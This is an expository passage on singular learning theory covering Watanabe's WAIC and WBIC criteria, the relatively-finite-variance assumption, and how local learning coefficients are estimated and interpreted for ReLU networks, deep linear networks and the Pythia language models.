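Practitioners rarely know the truth well enough to calculate λ or ν. Watanabe therefore introduced two criteria that require only the data and samples from a posterior. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the expected loss of the Bayes prediction:

WAIC = T_n + V_n/n

T_n is the training loss of the Bayes prediction. V_n is the functional variance, the sum over data points of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w). The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy by averaging the total loss nL_n(w) over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power β = 1/log n.

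Under the standard assumptions, the average of WAIC equals the average Bayes loss up to an error smaller than 1/n, and

WBIC = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n + U_n √(½λ log n) + O_p(1)

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero. It vanishes for regular models and for some singular ones.

The papers' abstracts are broader than their theorems. The 2009 paper concludes that the relations behind WAIC always apply, whatever the true distribution, but its theorems and the earlier ones cover only regular optima and realizable truths. The abstract of *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* also includes singular models that cannot express the truth, but in the text Watanabe assumes relatively finite variance and remarks that such models do not satisfy this assumption in general.

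Both criteria remain partly accurate in the two failures above. The table gives leading terms, averaged over data sets, and omits bounded contributions to the free energy. The WBIC entries and the WAIC entry for tied distributions come from direct calculation on the examples.

| Optimum | Bayes loss minus L₀ | WAIC minus L₀ | F_n minus nL₀ | WBIC minus nL₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, d parameters | d/(2n) | d/(2n) | (d/2) log n | (d/2) log n |
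| Curve around the truth | −0.165n^(−2/3) | −0.165n^(−2/3) | −0.495n^(1/3) + ⅓ log n | −0.495n^(1/3) + ½ log n |
| Two tied distributions | −0.399/√n | −0.399/√n | −0.798√n | −0.798√n |

For the curve around the truth, the training loss is on average 0.824n^(−2/3) below L₀, and adding V_n/n, where V_n is the functional variance, makes up 0.659n^(−2/3) of that gap. V_n grows like n^(1/3), whereas in the standard theory its average stays bounded.

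WBIC recovers the n^(1/3) term but overestimates the free energy by about (1/6) log n. Watanabe proves that, for any model and data set whose loss is not constant in w, exactly one β between 0 and 1 makes the average loss equal the free energy. In this example, that β is close to 3/(2 log n) for large n, instead of WBIC's 1/log n. A standard estimate of λ, which compares the average loss at two values of β, would give 1/2 here, although the volume function gives 1/4.

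For the tied distributions, WAIC is correct on average but misleading on most data sets. At n = 10,000 the posterior usually selects the distribution that happens to fit better, and V_n is almost zero. WAIC then underestimates the loss by about 0.008 on average. Fewer than 1 percent of data sets have S between −1 and 1, and on these V_n/n is roughly between 0.4 and 1. These rare large corrections make the overall average correct. WBIC works better here because it selects the same distribution as the free energy and differs from the free energy by only about log 2. Nagayasu and Watanabe left the behaviour of both criteria for tied optima as an open problem.

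Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each data point from the others. As Watanabe notes in the paper on WAIC and cross-validation, its expected value is by definition the expected Bayes loss at sample size n − 1, so it is correct on average whatever the true distribution is. It can still be misleading on individual data sets, for the same reason as WAIC.

The same paper proves a stronger relation under the variance bound. The Bayes loss minus L₀ and the cross-validation loss minus L_n(w₀) are each random, but their sum is 2λ/n to leading order. For the curve around the truth, the corresponding sum with WAIC in place of cross-validation is approximately −a*⁴, which is random and negative.

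### What the condition means for a network

For regression networks, the condition has a simple geometric form. Let h₀ be the best function the network can compute, r the difference between h₀ and the true output, and δ the difference between the network's current output and h₀. With Gaussian noise of variance one,

K = ½E[δ²] + E[rδ]

If outputs are bounded, the mean square of f lies between two positive multiples of E[δ²]. Relatively finite variance therefore holds exactly when K is at least a positive constant times E[δ²] near the optimal set, which learning theorists call a Bernstein condition. The bound can fail only if E[rδ] is negative and almost cancels the first term.

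This cannot happen if the network's functions form a convex set, meaning that every weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Moving a short way from h₀ towards any other function in the set cannot lower the loss, so E[rδ] ≥ 0 and K ≥ ½E[δ²]. A network that learns only its outgoing weights, which are confined to a box, therefore satisfies the condition. Learning the incoming weights usually makes the set non-convex, because an average of two one-unit functions generally needs two units.

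**Linear networks.** A network with two linear layers and H hidden units computes a matrix of rank at most H. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the true matrix has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ ⋯, more than H of them positive. The best approximation keeps the H largest. Near it, K/E[δ²] is at least about

½(1 − s_(H+1)/s_H)

so the condition holds whenever s_H is larger than s_(H+1). If they are equal, infinitely many different matrices are optimal and the condition fails.

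In the WBIC paper, Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 500 points from a random rank-3 matrix with six inputs and six outputs, and fitted networks with one to six hidden units to each. Networks with one or two units cannot express the truth. Their theoretical coefficients are 5.5 and 10, half the number of parameters left after removing the redundant directions, and the average estimates were 5.50 and 9.93. WBIC selected the correct three units for every data set.

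The earlier formula K″(b) = P(X > b) − q(b)h(b) gives examples of both failures for a ReLU unit. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], and let the network be relu(x − b) with its outgoing weight fixed at one. If the true output is 1 − x, then K″(b) = 0 for every b between −1 and 1. Since K′ is zero at b = 1, the loss is constant on this interval. Every b in the interval is optimal, although each gives a different function.

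If the true output is instead 1 − x − x² + (4/3)x³, the same formula gives

K(b) = b⁴/24 − b⁵/30

on that interval, with a unique minimum at b = 0. The mean square of f is about 0.64b². These are the exponents of Watanabe's example, so the posterior again settles at a distance of order n^(−1/6) from the best parameter, and the Gibbs error is of order n^(−2/3).

Both examples rely on a fixed outgoing weight and a carefully chosen truth. If the outgoing weights are free, misspecification rules out some singularities. Take a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, and suppose a unit is redundant at the best parameter, because it is dead or because the other units can reproduce its contribution. We can then move its kink to any b and give it a small outgoing weight of either sign. This cannot lower the loss, so E[r relu(x − b)] must be zero for every b, where r is the residual. Differentiating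 twice with respect to b gives q(b)r(b) = 0, where q is the input density. The residual is therefore zero wherever inputs occur, which means the network can express the truth.

So at the best parameter of a misspecified network of this kind, no unit is dead and no two units merge, provided the weight limits are loose enough for the argument to apply. The merged pair's coefficient of 4/3 therefore cannot arise there. Different functions can still tie for the best fit, and terms in the curvature can still cancel by accident. In a large network, the last few units may also improve the fit by much less than 1/n. There is then too little data to show that these units are needed, and the posterior behaves as if a smaller network could express the truth.

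Recent papers mostly assume relatively finite variance. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) defines a singular model as one that is not regular but has relatively finite variance. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) lists the condition among mild regularity requirements when applying WBIC to linear causal models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* requires it so that the Kullback-Leibler divergence behaves almost like a distance.

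Work that derives coefficients for specific networks usually avoids the problem by assuming a realizable truth. Kurumadani makes this assumption for networks with one hidden layer, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* makes it for polynomial networks. As of late 2026, no published work appears to verify relatively finite variance for a nonlinear network that learns all its weights and cannot express the truth.

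## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

Researchers estimate learning coefficients for ReLU image classifiers and for language models with billions of parameters, although nobody has shown that such networks meet Watanabe's assumptions. They sample weights near a trained network and record how much the loss rises. This measurement makes sense for any loss, analytic or not. But the sampler works at a finite scale, while the learning coefficient λ is defined as a limit, so the estimate can differ from λ.

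### The estimator

Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the usual method in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Let w* be the trained parameter and L_n(w) the average loss on n data points. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

with β = 1/log n. The samples come from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent raises the likelihood to the power β, as in WBIC. The second is a Gaussian localising term that keeps the samples near w*. WBIC is approximately nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n gives the formula. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ so that the samples cover the whole basin around w* without reaching neighbouring minima.

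A Langevin sampler draws the weights. Each step changes w by

(ε/2)(−nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)) + noise

where ∇L_batch is the gradient of the average loss on a small batch of data, and the noise in each coordinate has variance ε. A step costs about as much as a training step. Exact samplers correct their numerical errors by accepting or rejecting each step, but this requires the full data set. The small-batch sampler skips the correction and loses the guarantee that comes with it.

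Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, recommend computing the acceptance probability anyway, as a diagnostic, and tuning the step size until it averages between 0.9 and 0.95. Their advice on which way to adjust the step size is reversed. Steps that are too large inflate the estimate, and steps that are too small can keep the sampler from reaching equilibrium, which lowers it. A loss that is still rising slowly at the end of a run can also mean a serious underestimate.

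Lau and colleagues show how Watanabe's proofs extend to the density with the localising term, which has its own learning coefficient. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, this coefficient equals the local learning coefficient at w*, but this remains unproven. Some condition is necessary because, if γ stays fixed, the Gaussian is just a prior that is positive everywhere, and for large enough n the samples move to the best and most degenerate parameters, however far these are from w*.

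### Why the noise-free part needs no analyticity

Replace the random loss by its mean and write N = nβ. Ignoring the localising term, let

Z(N) = ∫ exp(−NK(w)) φ(w) dw

Differentiating log Z shows that N times the average of K over the samples is −d log Z/d log N, so the estimate is the slope of −log Z against log N. If the volume function follows a power law, possibly with logarithmic factors, then Z shrinks like N^(−λ) up to logarithmic factors, which suggests a slope of λ.

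Differentiating an asymptotic formula is not always legitimate, but here integration by parts justifies it. The slope equals

∫ v(s/N)(s − 1)e^(−s) ds / ∫ v(s/N)e^(−s) ds

with s running from zero to infinity. Under the power law, v(s/N)/v(1/N) tends to s^λ, and the ratio of integrals tends to

(Γ(λ + 2) − Γ(λ + 1))/Γ(λ + 1) = λ

This argument uses only the volume function, so it doesn't require a power series for K, a resolution of singularities or Watanabe's standard form. It gives 4/3 for two merged ReLU units and 5/4 for two merged softplus units.

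Raising the likelihood to the small power β also multiplies the noise by √β relative to the loss. This factor is 0.27 at n = 1,000,000 and tends to zero as n grows. The gap in the statistical theory for ReLU networks therefore matters less for this estimator than for the free energy at β = 1, though nobody has proved convergence for these networks.

At finite N, the slope describes the volume function only near excess losses of order 1/N. Several losses from earlier sections show the consequences:

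- For K = a²b² on a square, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With a million data points, N is about 72,000 and the slope is 0.42. The logarithm in the volume function lowers the slope by roughly (m − 1)/log N, which fades very slowly.
- For two merged softplus units of sharpness 100, the slope falls from about 4/3 to about 5/4 around N = 500,000.
- For K = exp(−1/|w|), λ is zero, but the slope is still 0.07 at N = 1,000,000.

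Lau and colleagues describe the learning capacity, a related measure by Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient. It levels off at small and at large n, with a sharp transition in between. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites a proof by Chen and Murfet that β sets the resolution at which the sampler probes the loss.

The slope also shows how large N must be. The samples' average excess loss is about λ/N, so N must be much larger than λ before they come close to the optimal set.

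### What the localising term changes

For a quadratic loss one can calculate the effect of γ exactly. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, the samples have variance 1/(Nh + γ) there, and the direction contributes

½ × h/(h + γ/N)

to the estimate, where the theory would assign it 1/2. Summed over all directions, this is half of MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure that counts only the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold. The threshold here is γ/N. Flatter directions are more sensitive still. A direction with K = w⁴ should contribute 1/4, but it does so only if γ is well below √N.

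The trained parameter must also be a minimum of the loss. The classifier whose loss was c/w has no minimum. With N = 1,000, γ = 1 and a trained weight of 5, the samples centre on w ≈ 11.4, where the loss is lower than at the trained weight, and the estimate is about −92. A negative estimate reveals the problem, but when the loss decreases in some directions and increases in many others, the contributions can add up to a plausible positive number.

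### Networks with known coefficients

The largest tests against exact values use deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices and have no activation function. Their exact learning coefficients are known because Aoyagi derived them in 2024. Furman and Lau generated random networks with up to 100 million parameters. They chose the number of layers and the widths at random, drew the matrix entries from a standard Gaussian, and then, with probability 1/2 for each matrix, replaced it with one of random rank. Each network generated its own training data, so the truth was realizable. The estimates agreed closely with the exact values across several orders of magnitude, both at the true parameter and at minima found by gradient descent.

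Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but the sampler measures a local one, and the two can differ considerably. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, by Atsuyoshi Muta and Masaaki Imaizumi, considers a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs whose true matrix has rank one. Three parameters that compute this matrix have local coefficients of 7, 10.5 and 7, and the global coefficient is 7. Furman and Lau expected the local and global values in their tests to be close but did not prove it. The agreement suggests that their random parameters were usually near the most degenerate part of the optimal set, or that all parts had similar coefficients.

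Linear networks are polynomials in their weights, so these tests are good evidence of how the sampler performs at scale, but they don't test how it handles the kinks in ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, Furman and Lau compared the small-batch sampler with one that uses the full data set and corrects its errors. The network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, and the data set size ranged from 100 to 100,000. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, which shows that small batches did little harm. However, both samplers started from the same parameter and used the same step size, so they could share an error.

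Furman and Lau thought the accuracy for nonlinear networks could not be checked until mathematicians derived more theoretical values, and some are now available. If the network has biases, it has 850 parameters and 40 hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar's result then implies λ = (850 − 40)/2 = 405, provided that the random true network has no symmetries beyond rescaling and permutation and that the inputs reach all its kinks. Comparing the estimates with this number would test their accuracy as well as their agreement. Kurumadani notes that his earlier formula, which covers only the smooth parts of the optimal set, sometimes differs greatly from known global coefficients. Estimates at a randomly chosen minimum could differ from the global coefficient for the same reason.

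The local learning coefficient does not change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants. The proof in *The Local Learning Coefficient* uses only this fact about volumes, so it covers the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant up to sampling error. However, they matched the sampler's step sizes to the known rescaling by hand, which practitioners cannot do for a trained network. The localising term is also not invariant, since rescaling changes the curvature h but not γ. The estimate can therefore stay constant only while Nh is much larger than γ in every curved direction.

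*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives theoretical local learning coefficients for a small ReLU network. The network compresses six features into two dimensions with a 2 × 6 matrix, then reconstructs them with the matrix's transpose and six biases. At certain critical points of the loss, the columns of the matrix form a regular polygon.

| Critical point | Local coefficient | Loss |
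|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, variant "5+" | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Counting dimensions explains the values. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the plane leaves its function unchanged, so 17 directions change the loss at the hexagon and λ is 17/2. At the pentagon, the sixth output unit is dead, so its two matrix entries and its bias can vary freely, which lowers λ by 3/2. The kink in ReLU makes the coefficient easier to calculate here because a dead unit's parameters have no effect at all on the loss.

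We can also use these numbers to predict which shape a Bayesian learner prefers. If the listed loss is the expected log loss, the hexagon's loss is lower than the pentagon's by 0.02055 per data point, but its larger learning coefficient adds an extra penalty of (3/2) log n. Ignoring bounded terms, the preference switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 450 data points. The variant "5+" has the same coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so at this level of approximation the learner never prefers it.

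### Hessian rank at five parameters that compute zero

Muta and Imaizumi also tested their theorem that, for an analytic loss, the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at a local minimum is at most 2λ. They used GELU and ReLU networks with three inputs and one output. The networks had one hidden layer of 5 units, one hidden layer of 10 units, or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. The true output was zero.

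They examined five parameters, w₁ to w₅, that reproduce it. At w_i, the incoming weights of the first i − 1 units in the last hidden layer are zero, as are the outgoing weights of the other units. All remaining weights are random. They drew 1,024 Gaussian inputs, ran the sampler for 2,500 steps of size 0.0003 with γ = 1, and discarded the first 750 steps.

For GELU, twice the estimated coefficient was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The eigenvalues shrank gradually, with no clear gap between small and zero, so the experiment could not check the exact rank. The ReLU results did not clearly support the theorem.

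Short runs may account for part of the disagreement. If the sampler uses Lau and colleagues' update, its variance in a flat direction is only 20 percent of the value it would eventually reach when recording starts, and 53 percent when the run ends. The samples then miss some places where moving far along one flat direction makes another direction steep.

The ReLU tests have a more basic problem, which a network with one input shows. Let two units have outgoing weights of one and incoming weights u and v, so that the output is relu(ux) + relu(vx), and let x be a standard Gaussian. If u and v have the same sign, both units are active on the same inputs and

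K = (u + v)²/4

If they have opposite signs, the units are never active together and

K = (u² + v²)/4

Multiplying u and v by r > 0 multiplies K by r² in both cases, so K is homogeneous of degree two. But it is not a quadratic function, because its formula changes from one quadrant to the next. Its Hessian has rank 1 in two quadrants and rank 2 in the other two, and does not exist at the origin. K still lies between two positive multiples of u² + v², so λ = 1. Software that follows the usual convention of taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0 returns a zero Hessian at the origin.

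One unit with zero incoming weights is enough to cause this if another unit has a zero outgoing weight, because the same two formulas then describe the leading part of the loss. In the ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the Hessian therefore exists at w₁, where all the outgoing weights are zero, but not at w₂, w₃, w₄ or w₅. At w₅, four units have zero incoming weights, and under the usual convention the plotted eigenvalues do not reflect those 12 weights, although moving any of them raises the loss. The experiment thus cannot show whether the inequality fails for ReLU, because one side of it is undefined at four of the five parameters.

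### Image classifiers and language models

For larger nonlinear networks no exact coefficient is available, so researchers check whether the estimates change in sensible ways. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with ReLU units, on the CIFAR-10 data set. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. Stronger L2 regularization also lowered the estimate. They advise comparing such estimates only between networks that differ in one respect, because the absolute values are uncalibrated.

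*Compressibility Measures Complexity* extends the method to Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compares estimates of the learning coefficient at successive training checkpoints with how far the weights can be compressed. The main compression method rounds every weight to a grid of n_q intervals. The critical n_q is the smallest that raises the loss by at most 0.5, and it rises with the estimated coefficient. Linear fits to this relationship have R² of at least 0.98 when some checkpoints are excluded.

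Other kinds of compression gave a less uniform picture:

- **Factorization.** Models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less factorization of their weight matrices, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship levelled off late in training.
- **Noise.** Tolerance for noise proportional to each weight mostly fell as the estimate rose. For noise of a fixed size the pattern was more complicated.
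- **Pruning.** Randomly removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the estimates.

The linear fits are weaker evidence for the theory than their R² suggests, because any two quantities that rise smoothly over the same checkpoints would be strongly correlated. The estimated coefficient and the critical n_q both rise during training, and the paper's plots against training step look much like its plots against the coefficient.

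The theory also predicts that the number of bits per weight, log₂ n_q, is linear in λ, whereas the fits are linear in n_q itself. At a loss tolerance of 0.5, the leading term of the predicted formula is λ/d bits per weight. Since λ is at most d/2 in the theory, this is at most half a bit, or n_q ≈ 1.4, which is fewer intervals than the rounding scheme needs to work. The constants that the formula omits must therefore account for most of the measured value.

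Curvature alone could produce a rising relationship, because rounding and the sampler both move every weight a little. These movements raise the loss more in a model whose loss is more sharply curved.

The survey *Math for AI safety* reports a larger application by 2026, in which related estimators from the same theory found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. It calls the validation of this research programme preliminary.

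### Checking the Pythia study against the assumptions

The Pythia study runs four sampling chains with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Each chain has 200 steps for models with fewer than a billion parameters and 100 steps for larger models.

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic log likelihood ratio | Holds | GELU, softmax attention and layer normalization are all analytic |
| Compact parameter set | Fails, probably harmlessly | The sampler has no hard boundary, but the localising term keeps it near w* |
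| Independent data | Fails for single tokens | Tokens in the same text depend on one another; treating whole texts as data points would help |
| Realizable truth | Fails | No Pythia model reproduces the distribution of its training text |
| Relatively finite variance | Unknown | Nobody has verified it for such a network |
| w* is a local minimum | Fails | The checkpoints come from the middle of training, between steps 2,000 and 90,000 |
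| β = 1/log n with large n | Fails | nβ = 30 would match a data set of about 150 points |
| Negligible localising term | Fails except in very steep directions | γ/N = 10, so a direction with curvature 10 contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2 |
| Converged sampler | Unknown | The chains are short, and the usual convergence theorems assume long chains and shrinking steps |

Analyticity, the assumption that causes most of the problems for ReLU networks, is one of the few that hold here. The most serious failure is that nβ is small. By definition, the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss per token. A model that guesses uniformly among roughly 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so an estimate above 325 would require sampled networks that predict worse than random guessing. Muta and Imaizumi's theorem implies that a model at a local minimum whose Hessian has rank above 650 has a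 learning coefficient above 325. For a network with billions of parameters, the reported numbers are therefore unlikely to be the exponents in Watanabe's formulas.

If most directions have curvature well below 10 and the loss is roughly quadratic over the sampled region, the estimate is about one twentieth of the total curvature. A direction with K = w⁴ would contribute about 0.001 instead of 1/4, so the estimate would barely reflect the degeneracy that distinguishes singular models from regular ones.

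Estimates are also harder to compare across model sizes, because the step size falls from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. The study also scales the steps according to the size of recent gradients, which affects how fast the chains converge. Without that scaling, the smallest model's chain would settle within a few dozen steps, while the largest model's chain would reach only 9 percent of its final variance in a flat direction. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are safer because the checkpoints share the same settings.

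*Compressibility Measures Complexity* lists sensitivity to settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as its main limitations. It also reports that estimation was unstable at β = 1/log n.

### The dispute over what the estimates mean

Supporters can defend the estimator without claiming that it recovers λ. Furman and Lau point out that its inventors first presented it as a complexity measure inspired by the learning coefficient, and only later claimed that it was accurate, for deep linear networks. On this view, the estimate is useful if it detects changes in a network that other measurements miss. The ResNet18 results support this defence, since the training loss alone could not distinguish those networks. The Pythia results support it less, because a simple measure of curvature might have done as well.

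Researchers sometimes cite a preference for low learning coefficients to explain why neural networks learn simple functions. Skalse's 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* called this explanation tautological, because the coefficient measures how easily a given model can represent a function, and the explanation therefore assumes that simple functions are easy for the model to represent. More accurate sampling would not answer this objection.

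Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example. Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. A model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 computes

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

If f₁ is the truth, the optimum is w = 1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is the truth, the optimum is w = 0, where K is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If we accept an excess loss of up to one thousandth of the gap between the two functions, about 65 percent of parameters under a uniform prior count as f₂, the lookup table, and only 0.4 percent count as f₁.

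They consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network define a computation instead of blending two finished functions. They suspect that for neural networks the coefficient may track a notion of simplicity that does not depend on the model, but leave the question for future work. Skalse's objection therefore remains unanswered until someone shows which functions have low coefficients in realistic architectures.

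A further question is whether the coefficient matters for networks trained by gradient descent. Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound that does not require Bayesian learning. For analytic losses and realizable truths, the gap between expected and training loss near an optimal parameter w₀ is, with high probability, at most

96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here λ is the local coefficient at w₀, δ is the radius of the neighbourhood, L, B and C are constants, and a smaller η lowers the bound but also the probability that it holds. They see this as theoretical support for the link between low estimates of λ and good test performance. The support is limited for two reasons. First, with λ = 7, L = B = 1 and a million data points, the first term of the bound alone is 0.36. Second, the proof uses the rank of the Hessian and only at the end replaces it with 2λ, an upper bound on the rank. The version with the rank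 is at least as strong, so the result gives no reason to prefer λ to the rank as a predictor.

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by repeating their measurements at several values of nβ. If the volume function follows a power law over the relevant range and the localising term is negligible, the estimate should hardly change. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that it does change with β. For the language models studied so far, the estimates therefore describe how the loss responds to perturbations of one particular size.
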